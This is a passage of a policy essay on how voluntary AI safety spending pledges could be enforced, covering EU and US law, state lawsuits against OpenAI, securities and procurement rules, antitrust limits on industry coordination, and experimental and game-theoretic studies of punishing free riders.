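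Signing the code is voluntary. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission must consider their commitments under the code when it sets a fine. If a signatory gave its safety team 2 per cent of its compute after promising 10, the Commission could cite this as evidence that the company was not managing its risks properly, though the shortfall alone would probably not be an infringement.

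A false answer would be riskier for the firm. If the Commission formally asked how much compute went to safety and the firm replied 10 per cent when the true figure was 2 per cent, the Commission could fine it up to 3 per cent of turnover for the misleading answer alone. Of these laws, only the EU AI Act could fine a firm more for lying about safety spending than the spending would have cost.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

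A voluntary promise can also become enforceable through laws that aren't specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices in the United States, and states have similar laws. Under Florida's law, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably.

These laws punish misleading statements, so much depends on what a firm said and when. A pledge is deceptive from the start if the firm never meant to keep it, but this is hard to prove. A firm that meant its pledge and later changed its mind has not lied, although it may mislead people if it continues to advertise the pledge. The simplest case is a false progress report, because an auditor can check a claim about past spending, such as "We spent 10 per cent".

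The statement must also matter to consumers. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework may never have heard of the developer's spending pledge, so a court might decide the pledge didn't affect their choice. A pledge that a firm repeats in its advertising, or in sales material for hospitals and banks, would be easier to enforce.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order or settlement first, and can then seek fines if the company violates it. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* gives Google as an example. The FTC accused the company in 2011 of deceiving consumers about privacy, and Google settled. A year later the FTC brought a second case, over users of Apple's Safari browser, and Google paid $22.5 million, then a record. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion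 for violating an earlier order.

A firm that breaks a spending pledge for the first time might therefore have to do little more than pay legal fees and promise not to do it again. After that, penalties can rise quickly because the FTC can count each violation separately. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) cites a maximum of $53,088 per violation under a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. That rule doesn't cover spending pledges, but at the same rate the FTC would need about 15,000 violations to take back $800 million.

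### Florida's case against OpenAI

States can often seek fines for a first offence. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman promised 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power to the superalignment team and that the company delivered only 1 to 2 per cent.

Florida's complaint dates the pledge to 2022, but Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* gives the correct year, 2023. The complaint also leaves out that the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured at the time. OpenAI could reply that it never made the promise Florida describes. Florida's evidence for the 1 to 2 per cent figure comes from the New Yorker's investigation, so the state would still need witnesses or company records to prove it.

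Florida also leaves the pledge out of its list of statements it calls deceptive, which includes OpenAI's claims that safety is a core part of its mission and that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The complaint uses the pledge as background in a part about Altman's management. The state could therefore win without the court deciding whether OpenAI broke its pledge.

Florida seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Reaching $800 million would take at least 80,000 violations. The total could be very large if the court counted each misled user as a violation, since the complaint alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, but quite small if it counted each misleading advertisement instead.

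Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. A company's fine falls mainly on its shareholders, while the people who set the safety budget may keep their jobs and bonuses. Personal liability could deter a chief executive with a much smaller penalty, although it might also make executives reluctant to sign any pledge.

The case has moved slowly. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists as under deliberation. Florida sued almost three years after OpenAI made the pledge and two years after it disbanded the team, which was too late for rivals deciding whether to match OpenAI's spending.

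### Other state cases

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has protections for different ages (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). These cases concern the product's effects on users, and the reported claims do not include a broken spending pledge.

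Stan reports that Arkansas seeks fines of $10,000 per violation, or $20,000 if the victim was elderly or disabled. The state has also asked for an order halting tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors are satisfied with the safeguards, and for a ban on self-improving models until the company can show they would respect human values.

An order like this could cost a firm more than a fine. A firm with an annual turnover of $40 billion would lose $1 billion in sales if having to delay a model cut its sales by a tenth for three months. A court could also order a firm that broke a spending pledge to spend the missing money on safety, which would help the public more than a payment to the state treasury. But courts may hesitate to supervise a research budget, and a ban on testing could stop safety tests along with risky ones.

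Alabama has used its deception law to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents. Such subpoenas could help enforce a spending pledge even in a case about something else, because internal budgets may show that a firm's public claims were false.

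Lawsuits by many states can lead to very large payments. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. If the invented firm faced a penalty that large, a 4.4 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But states are more likely to seek such sums, and juries to award them, for harm to children than for an underfunded research team, and a firm can underspend for years before anyone is hurt.

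### The FTC investigation

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which both companies have used to examine safety incidents. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit. A spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

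Each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing material suggests the agency may compare what the companies told the public with what they did. No report mentions a request for safety budgets, although documents about safeguards could reveal some spending.

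On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that a spokesperson, who would not give details, said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic filed its prospectus the same day and warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

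By 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). An investigation does not mean that a company broke the law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said of the incidents that the logs showed AI systems following their instructions, which would make it harder for a company to blame a model for acting on its own.

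The investigation also matters for the Accord, which has no penalties of its own. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Trump and Ferguson insist on strict enforcement of existing laws. The government's Super Intelligence Force is considering how liability laws could apply to AI companies. The FTC could treat it as deception if a signatory told customers that it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, but the agency would have a much weaker case if the signatory missed the deadline and admitted it.

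### Safety claims in a prospectus

Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over its statements about safety. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. For statements outside the offering documents, such as a later speech, investors usually have to show intent or recklessness.

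A spending figure would be much easier to challenge than a general commitment. Courts often dismiss claims over vague statements such as "we care deeply about safety", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. But "we devoted 10 per cent of our compute to safety last year" is a factual claim. A promise about next year's spending is safer for the company, especially with specific warnings about what might stop the company from keeping it.

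The Los Angeles Times counted 42 mentions in Anthropic's prospectus of the firm's "Company Purpose", which is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. The company also warns, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". No figure for safety spending has come to light from the prospectus, so investors would probably have to base a case on broader claims about how the company manages risk.

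Damages could be large. The newspaper reported that Anthropic was expected to raise about $100 billion. If a company raised that much and its shares fell by 2 per cent because of a false safety claim, its investors would lose $2 billion. A $2 billion penalty would deter the invented firm if the chance of detection were at least 40 per cent.

But investors lose money only if the share price falls, and underspending on safety may not make it fall. Some shareholders would be pleased that the firm saved $800 million. The price would drop if investors expected the underspending to drive away customers, attract regulators or make an accident more likely. Securities law protects investors from the financial effects of a broken pledge, but it gives no claim to people outside the company who face more danger as a result.

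The Securities and Exchange Commission can fine companies without waiting for investors to sue. In 2023 a subsidiary of the asset manager DWS agreed to pay $19 million over misleading statements about how it took environmental and social factors into account. It too had advertised procedures that it did not fully carry out. The fine was much larger than SB 53 allows for one violation, but only about 2 per cent of the invented firm's saving.

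Investors who want Anthropic to spend more on safety have few other ways to make it do so. According to the Los Angeles Times, holders of ordinary public shares will never have more than 49.9 per cent of the votes, because the founders jointly control a share that carries the rest. Investors can sell their shares, and if enough of them do, the company will find it more expensive to raise money. Delaware law also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over its duty to balance profit with its public purpose, if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But a suit over the size of a safety budget would be hard to win, because courts usually accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

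### Contracts and procurement

A firm can make its pledge binding by putting it in a contract. A hospital or bank could require its AI supplier to spend 10 per cent of its compute on safety and to provide an auditor's report every year. If the supplier fell short, the customer could end the contract or claim damages.

Ordinary damages would be small, because a customer can rarely show that it lost money when its supplier cut a research budget. The contract could instead set the damages in advance, for example as a refund of 20 per cent of the year's fees. A customer paying $50 million would get $10 million back, so it would take 80 such customers to cancel out the $800 million that the firm saved. Courts may also refuse to enforce an agreed sum that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

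Governments can ask for more because they are large buyers. If a US federal contract required the pledge, a company that knowingly gave false figures to get paid could be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. If the government paid $300 million and a court treated all of it as lost, the company would owe $900 million, enough to deter it if the chance of detection were at least 89 per cent. But a court might well find a smaller loss, since the government would have received working software.

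The False Claims Act also improves detection, because employees can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. A researcher who knew the safety figures were false would have a financial reason to come forward, which might partly make up for the risk of losing their job. No major AI company is known to have accepted a contract that requires safety spending, so these possibilities remain untested.

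### Would penalties make firms promise less?

If regulators punish companies for breaking voluntary promises, the companies may stop making them. An AI firm's lawyer would probably suggest replacing "10 per cent of our compute" with "substantial resources", which sounds almost as good and can't be proved false. Regulators would also fine a firm that promised 10 per cent and delivered 8, but not a careless firm that promised nothing.

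There are some signs that fear of penalties is already weakening companies' promises. The companies commit in the Accord only that they "will aim" to hold board committee meetings, and Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework that California can enforce. Neither proves that fear of penalties was the cause, and Anthropic cited competition as the reason for its largest retreat, from its promise to pause.

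One response is to set a mandatory minimum, so that a firm can't avoid penalties by promising nothing. Companies that want to stand out could still pledge more. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI repeated their calls for tighter guardrails on 30 November, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). But their interests may not match the public's. Baker Botts reports that Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win regulations that protect them from competition.

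A spending minimum would also need a legal definition of safety work, which the industry doesn't have. A law could start by requiring every large developer to publish its spending in the same few categories. Firms could still choose how much to spend, but they could no longer hide the amount behind vague language and would face penalties for false figures.

Another possibility is a safe harbour, which protects a firm from penalties if it meets certain conditions. SB 53 has a limited one for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A safe harbour for spending pledges could cover firms that have their figures audited, disclose any shortfall promptly and make up the shortfall plus 10 per cent the next year. The invented firm would then owe $880 million in extra safety spending. If the fine for a concealed shortfall were $1.2 billion, the firm would save money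 on average by disclosing whenever it thought the chance of detection was above 73 per cent.

Without the extra 10 per cent, a firm could repay late at no cost and would treat the safe harbour as an interest-free loan. The deadline matters because safety research that arrives a year late may be of little use if the firm has already released a dangerous model.

Penalties can also rise with the shortfall. Under a flat fine of $1.2 billion, a firm that delivered 9.5 per cent would pay as much as one that delivered 2 per cent, so a firm that expected to miss narrowly might as well miss by a lot. If the fine were one and a half times the shortfall, the first firm would owe $75 million and the second would still owe $1.2 billion. The same 67 per cent chance of detection would deter both. Small audit errors would also cost honest firms much less, which should make them more willing to commit to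 a specific figure.

The objection is most convincing when a regulator wants to punish an honest firm for missing an ambitious voluntary target, and much weaker when a firm has lied about its spending. A firm can avoid a penalty for lying by reporting a shortfall truthfully, and rivals need that information whether or not the firm kept its promise.

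## Sanctions by rivals and industry bodies

Rivals can punish a firm for breaking a pledge even if the firm broke no law. They don't have to wait for a regulator, but they have to bear the cost themselves.

### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would pay to punish free riders. They had 112 students at the University of Zurich play the game that Fischbacher and colleagues later used to study conditional cooperation. In each group of four, every student has 20 tokens, and each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four.

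The students played ten rounds of this ordinary game and ten rounds with a second stage, in which they saw how much each other player had given and could assign that player up to ten punishment points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for the round by 10 per cent. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, five points cost 9 and ten cost 30.

A little punishment makes free riding unprofitable in this game. If all four students give everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. A student who gives nothing while the others give everything gets 44, but only 30.8 if each of the others assigns them one punishment point. Punishing costs each of the others only 1 token, but a purely selfish student who would never meet the group again would not pay it.

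| Average contribution, out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of students gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it. Students mostly punished people who had given less than the average, and punished them more heavily the further below it they were. In the groups that stayed together, students who had held something back were punished 125 times, and in 89 per cent of those cases they gave more in the next round.

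Punishment uses up money, so higher contributions don't necessarily leave a group better off. The stable groups at first earned less with punishment than without it, but they earned more from the fourth round onwards, and about 20 per cent more in the last round.

Frontier AI developers are more like the stable groups because they face the same few rivals year after year. But the students knew exactly what everyone had given, whereas AI firms can't see each other's safety budgets.

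### Punishing on unreliable information

In Ambrus and Greiner (2012), *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, 339 students at the University of New South Wales had to decide whom to punish when their information was sometimes wrong. They played 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, a student either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, which gave each group member 10 tokens.

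Some groups saw accurate records of who had contributed. In the others, every contribution had a 10 per cent chance of appearing as "no contribution". The groups also differed in how they could punish, and some could not punish. In others, each token spent on punishment cost the target 3 tokens, up to what the target had earned from the game that round. In the rest, it cost the target 6 tokens, with no limit.

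| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, unreliable records | Earnings, unreliable records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Standard | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Severe | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With unreliable records, standard punishment more than doubled contributions but left students with an average of 19.1 tokens a round, less than the 20 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. They also earned less than students who could not punish. Ambrus and Greiner found this difference statistically significant in a regression, but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Severe punishment raised contributions much further, but it was so expensive when used that students earned about as much as they would have without any punishment.

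This is partly because punished contributors became less likely to contribute again. Students also used standard punishment more than twice as much when the records were unreliable.

Monitors may mistake an AI firm that contributes for a free rider, but they may also mistake a free rider for a contributor, because a firm can pass off product work as safety research. This second error was impossible in the experiment. However, a firm can show its records to an auditor before anyone sanctions it, while the students in the experiment had no way to explain themselves.

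Better information seems to be a good substitute for harsher penalties. The students earned about as much under standard punishment with accurate records as under severe punishment with unreliable records.

It also helps if the group decides on punishment together. In a later experiment (Ambrus and Greiner 2015, *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*), members voted on whether to punish someone, and a majority had to agree. Groups cooperated more and earned more than when individuals punished on their own, even with unreliable information. This was mainly because voting curbed the punishment of people who had contributed. Firms could similarly require a majority to accept an auditor's finding before any of them acts on it. But a majority of competitors might also want to weaken a rival to win its customers, an incentive the students in these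 experiments did not have.

### Who pays for the punishment

If one firm punishes a free rider and gets it to contribute again, every honest firm benefits. This creates second-order free riding, in which firms leave the burden of punishing rule-breakers to others.

Suppose one of the five firms in the earlier game stops spending on safety, and a campaign to make it resume would cost 60. If the campaign works, the firm spends its 100 again and each of the other four gains 40. No firm would pay 60 alone to gain 40, although the four would gain 160 together and could split the cost at 15 each. If the campaign cost only 20, a firm would be willing to run it alone, but each would prefer that another did.

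The Zurich students partly overcame this problem, probably because, as Fehr and Gächter suggest, people strongly dislike being the "sucker". A company's board is less likely to spend shareholders' money punishing a rival out of indignation.

Communities that share a resource have found more practical solutions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many of them in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of villages and associations that managed pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, in some cases for centuries. Two of the features that the long-lasting arrangements shared concern monitoring and punishment.

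The monitors either used the resource themselves or were accountable to those who did, and they often had a private reason to do the job well. Where farmers took turns to use an irrigation channel, the farmer waiting for water watched the one about to finish, which took almost no extra effort. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine, so the fines covered the cost of enforcing the rule.

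Sanctions were also graduated, starting small for a first or minor offence and rising with seriousness and repetition. A small penalty shows the offender that others have noticed, and reassures everyone else that people can't break the rules unseen. It also does little harm to someone who made an honest mistake.

AI firms could copy the graduated sanctions of Ostrom's villagers by asking for a private explanation after a first missed pledge, publishing the shortfall after a second, and ending joint research with a firm that kept missing pledges. Starting with mild sanctions would limit the harm from false alarms that Ambrus and Greiner observed. But a warning would have little effect on a firm that expects to win the AI race within two years, whereas the villagers expected to depend on the same pasture for the rest of their lives.

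### A model of commitments and penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race in which only teams that have promised to work safely can be punished for failing to. The promise in the model concerns conduct, not spending. It starts with a race that has no promises:

1. Two teams race to complete 100 steps of development. The winner gets a prize of 10,000, which the teams share if they finish together.
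2. A team that works safely pays 1 per round and moves forward one step. A team that works unsafely pays nothing and moves forward 1.5 steps.
3. The teams also share 4 per round from the sale of early products, in proportion to their speed.
4. If a team wins by working unsafely, there is some risk that a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

The formulas give these average payoffs per round when the risk of disaster is 60 per cent:

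| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Team works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team works unsafely | 61 | 30.8 |

Each team does better by working unsafely whatever its rival does, although each would get 51 if both worked safely and only 30.8 if both worked unsafely. Han and colleagues find that the teams' individual and joint interests conflict when the risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, both teams do better if they race, and above it they tend to work safely without outside pressure.

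The model then lets each team offer, at a small cost, to commit to safety before the race begins. The commitment takes effect only if both teams agree. If one of them breaks it, the other can slow the offender down but loses some speed itself. In another version, an institution slows the offender down and the honest team pays nothing. Teams can follow five strategies:

| Strategy | Commits? | What it does |
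|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Works safely if the other team also commits, and punishes it for cheating |
| Non-punisher | Yes | Works safely if the other team also commits, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely anyway |
| Open racer | No | Works unsafely |
| Independent | No | Works safely |

Non-punishers are second-order free riders because they rely on punishers to keep cheats rare. The version with an institution has no punishers because it doesn't need them.

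Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. At low risk, open racers dominate. Punishers dominate in the lower part of the range where individual and joint interests conflict, and independents at higher risks. Each of these outcomes is the best one for the teams as a group at that level of risk.

This pattern appeared whether or not punishment was efficient, but there was less unsafe work in the range of conflict when punishment slowed the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. In the favourable case, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the punisher faster. In the unfavourable case, both lose a full step per round, so the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5, and some cheats survive in the population. Teams that could commit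 did less unsafe work in much of the range of conflict than teams that could only punish. Punishment by an institution gave similar results to punishment by a rival, but a weaker penalty was less effective where interests conflicted.

### Why spare firms that never committed?

In the model, teams that race openly are not punished, because nobody knows in advance how risky a new technology is. At a risk of 20 per cent, two teams that race earn 61.6 each per round, compared with 51 if both work safely. Punishing all unsafe work would stop them from racing even though racing would leave both better off. A regulator could in principle punish unsafe work only when the risk is high, but it would have to know the risk before the technology was in wide use.

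Teams that race openly still face some consequences. A punisher works safely only with a team that has also committed, so it races against any team that refuses. At a risk of 60 per cent, this means a team that refuses to commit gets 30.8 per round instead of 51. Such a team is also honest about what it will do, whereas a cheat gains by making other teams believe it will be careful.

This reasoning works less well for AI. In the model, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. Suppose a disaster instead wiped out both teams and cost the public ten times what the two could have earned together. Safe work would then be better for society at any risk above about 3 per cent, rather than 33 per cent. Between those levels, the model's rule would wrongly let teams race without penalty.

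The model also has only two teams. Han and colleagues argue that adding teams would not change the broad conclusions, but they leave group commitments to future work. If a commitment needs everyone's agreement and each firm is independently 90 per cent likely to agree, two firms reach one 81 per cent of the time and five firms only 59 per cent. An honest team with a single rival also knows that nobody else will punish that rival for cheating, whereas one of five can wait for another firm to act.

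The model also assumes that honest teams always recognise a cheat. If they were wrong as often as the records in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, they would sometimes slow down teams that had kept their promises, and refusing to commit would look more attractive. Teams in the model also choose only between safe and unsafe work, which leaves out the many levels of safety spending in between.

These problems weaken the case for punishing firms that break their promises less than they weaken the case for sparing all other firms. This is another reason to add a mandatory minimum where a danger reaches the public.

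### What a firm can do to a rival

In the model a firm can slow its rival down directly. Real firms have weaker options.

| Response to a broken pledge | Cost to the firm that punishes | Who else it harms | Would a firm do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the evidence | Low | Few people, if the evidence is right | Probably |
| Exclude the offender from a forum | Low | Other members, who learn less about the offender | Sometimes |
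| Withhold safety research | Low | Anyone the offender's models might hurt | Only if the research isn't urgent |
| Stop spending on shared safety | None, because it saves money | Everyone | Yes |

Publishing the evidence is the most promising sanction, because one firm can do it cheaply and without anyone's permission. Han and colleagues also suggest damaging a cheating firm's public reputation as a penalty. Bad publicity hurts the firm only if customers, staff or regulators care. They may distrust an accusation from a competitor, and would find an auditor's report more persuasive.

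A firm can withhold safety research from a rival only if it hasn't already published it. Withholding can also be self-defeating, since a method for containing models is most valuable at the firm that is worst at containing them. An honest firm that found a serious flaw in a careless rival's safeguards would probably want to tell the rival at once. It could more credibly threaten to withhold commercial benefits, such as early access to shared testing tools.

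Industry forums are most useful when every important firm belongs, which makes expulsion a difficult sanction to use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices. A founding member would lose some prestige if it were expelled, but its expulsion would also deprive the other members of one of their few regular sources of information about it.

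The punishment a firm has the strongest incentive to carry out is cutting its own safety spending. In the five-firm game, a firm that stops spending 100 saves a net 60 in that quarter. This saving makes the threat believable and avoids second-order free riding. However, the cut harms the honest firms and the public as well as the offender.

A supplier could do much more damage. If Nvidia refused to sell chips to a developer that broke its promises, that developer would slow down. Nvidia signed the Accord, but it would lose sales by refusing. If it refused at the request of the developer's competitors, Nvidia and those competitors would probably face a serious antitrust case.

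### Competition law

US antitrust law forbids agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain competition. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini used it to challenge the industry's talk of slowing down, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying US subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

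According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs cite as evidence Amodei's 12 September essay calling for a slower pace, and the responses from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all agreed with it the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement signed by senior employees of several AI companies, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

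According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint". They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let the company split off. The ruling did not decide whether the four companies had an illegal agreement.

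The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the firms had an agreement. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", but sharing an opinion is different from promising to act on it. Courts usually require evidence of an agreement beyond the fact that rivals behaved alike. A firm that watches its rivals and decides alone to match their safety spending therefore faces fairly little legal risk. The conditional clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's published policies are probably less risky than a pact with penalties would be.

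If firms make an agreement, they can't count on safety as a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The court replied that antitrust law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

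The legal risk of a pledge would therefore depend on its details. Firms that jointly promised to spend at least 10 per cent of their compute on safety would not be directly limiting their products, although subscribers could argue that the compute would otherwise have improved those products. A joint promise to spend no more than 5 per cent of compute on new capabilities, as in the AI Futures Project plan, would be much harder to defend without a law supporting it. Exchanging detailed budgets is also risky for rivals, which is another reason to let an auditor see the figures and publish only the safety share.

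Antitrust law also restricts how firms can punish each other. One firm can usually choose whom to share research with, but a joint refusal to deal with a competitor is more suspect. Expelling a member from an industry group is not automatically illegal, but it becomes legally risky when the group controls something a firm needs to compete. Members would most fear expulsion from such groups.

### Who can grant a waiver?

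Amodei foresaw this problem in his September essay, which asked the government to mediate discussions between AI companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Altman disagreed about the urgency, writing that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start giving the public confidence in its safety (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

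They may both be right about different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI needs no exemption to admit outside evaluators or publish its safety spending, but a joint limit on the pace of development might require one. Felstead had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had raised.

A waiver from the Trump administration would also offer only partial protection. The Justice Department and the FTC can say they don't intend to sue, but private customers such as the four subscribers still could. Full protection would require an act of Congress. Existing law already offers a little protection for joint research, since firms that notify the government of a research venture can limit any damages they owe to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times the loss.

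The Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards, which led Crowell & Moring to warn of antitrust concerns. The risk depends on what the signatories discuss, and an endorsement from the president does not change that. Agreeing on how to test whether a model can escape from its test environment is fairly ordinary work for a standards group, but discussing when each firm will release its next model would go beyond that work.

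Fear of a lawsuit may discourage cooperation even where it would be legal. According to Lawfare, AI companies worry that working together on safety will attract scrutiny from the Justice Department or the FTC. Some of their own staff think they must cooperate anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate".

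Companies also face legal action for failing to slow down. In November, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models (Tom's Guide, *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*). A firm that slowed down on its own could cite this in its defense in both lawsuits, but it would fall behind its rivals.

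### A self-regulatory body

An industry body with government backing could avoid several of these problems. In July Hassabis called for a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to carry out the idea, according to the Lithuanian news site diena.lt.

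FINRA is a private nonprofit organisation funded largely by its members' fees. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its power comes from the law, which requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker that FINRA expels can't simply carry on in business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and this supervision gives the rules some protection from antitrust lawsuits.

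Hassabis argued that the AI body would need a large budget, probably mostly from industry, to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. Industry funding would also reduce second-order free riding, because every member would pay for enforcement before anyone knew who would break the rules. As with the shared pool that paid Gujarat's auditors, companies could pay for inspections without choosing the inspectors. The American nuclear industry set up a self-regulator after the Three Mile Island accident.

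The proposal covers testing before release and does not mention budgets. But a body that already had inspectors at every large developer could check spending pledges at little extra cost. It could also apply graduated sanctions and decide by majority vote, as the groups did in Ambrus and Greiner's later experiment.

Unless the law required membership, a company that disliked an industry body's decision could leave, so expulsion, the body's harshest penalty, would do little to deter such a company. If three companies supplied most of the body's budget, inspectors might also hesitate to fail one of their models. Government supervision and a board with a majority from outside the industry would help.

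### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Critics suspect that the largest companies want safety rules partly because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of using safety as a cover for forming a "cartel". According to diena.lt, he accepts that AI needs safeguards but asks who writes the rules, who gets to take part and whose interests the rules protect.

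Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, shares this suspicion. The newsletter AI Central reports, without quoting him, that he has publicly described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy to build a moat, meaning that compliance costs would keep competitors out. AI Central itself also takes this view. It argues that the Accord lets six companies define rules that may later become law, based on safety teams and board oversight they already have, while smaller developers and those that release their models for anyone to download would have to build both from nothing.

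Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Anthropic's call for mandatory testing would bring new accusations of this kind.

Gomez has a commercial interest here, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, but his argument holds for rules that cost every firm about the same. A thorough audit costing $5 million a year would equal 0.05 per cent of compute spending at a firm that spends $10 billion, but 10 per cent at a start-up that spends $50 million. A body run by the largest developers would have little reason to make its tests cheaper.

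The objection is weaker against spending pledges, because a pledge set as a share of compute spending grows with the firm. Under a 10 per cent pledge, a firm that spends $10 billion on compute would owe $1 billion, and the start-up would owe $5 million. The audit would still be a heavier burden for the start-up, so a sensible scheme would exempt firms below a certain size or capability, or pay for their audits from the larger members' fees.

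A slowdown in which the leading companies really held back their most advanced models would give a competitor like Cohere time to catch up. A licensing rule would hurt Cohere more if it left the leaders' pace unchanged and made catching up expensive.

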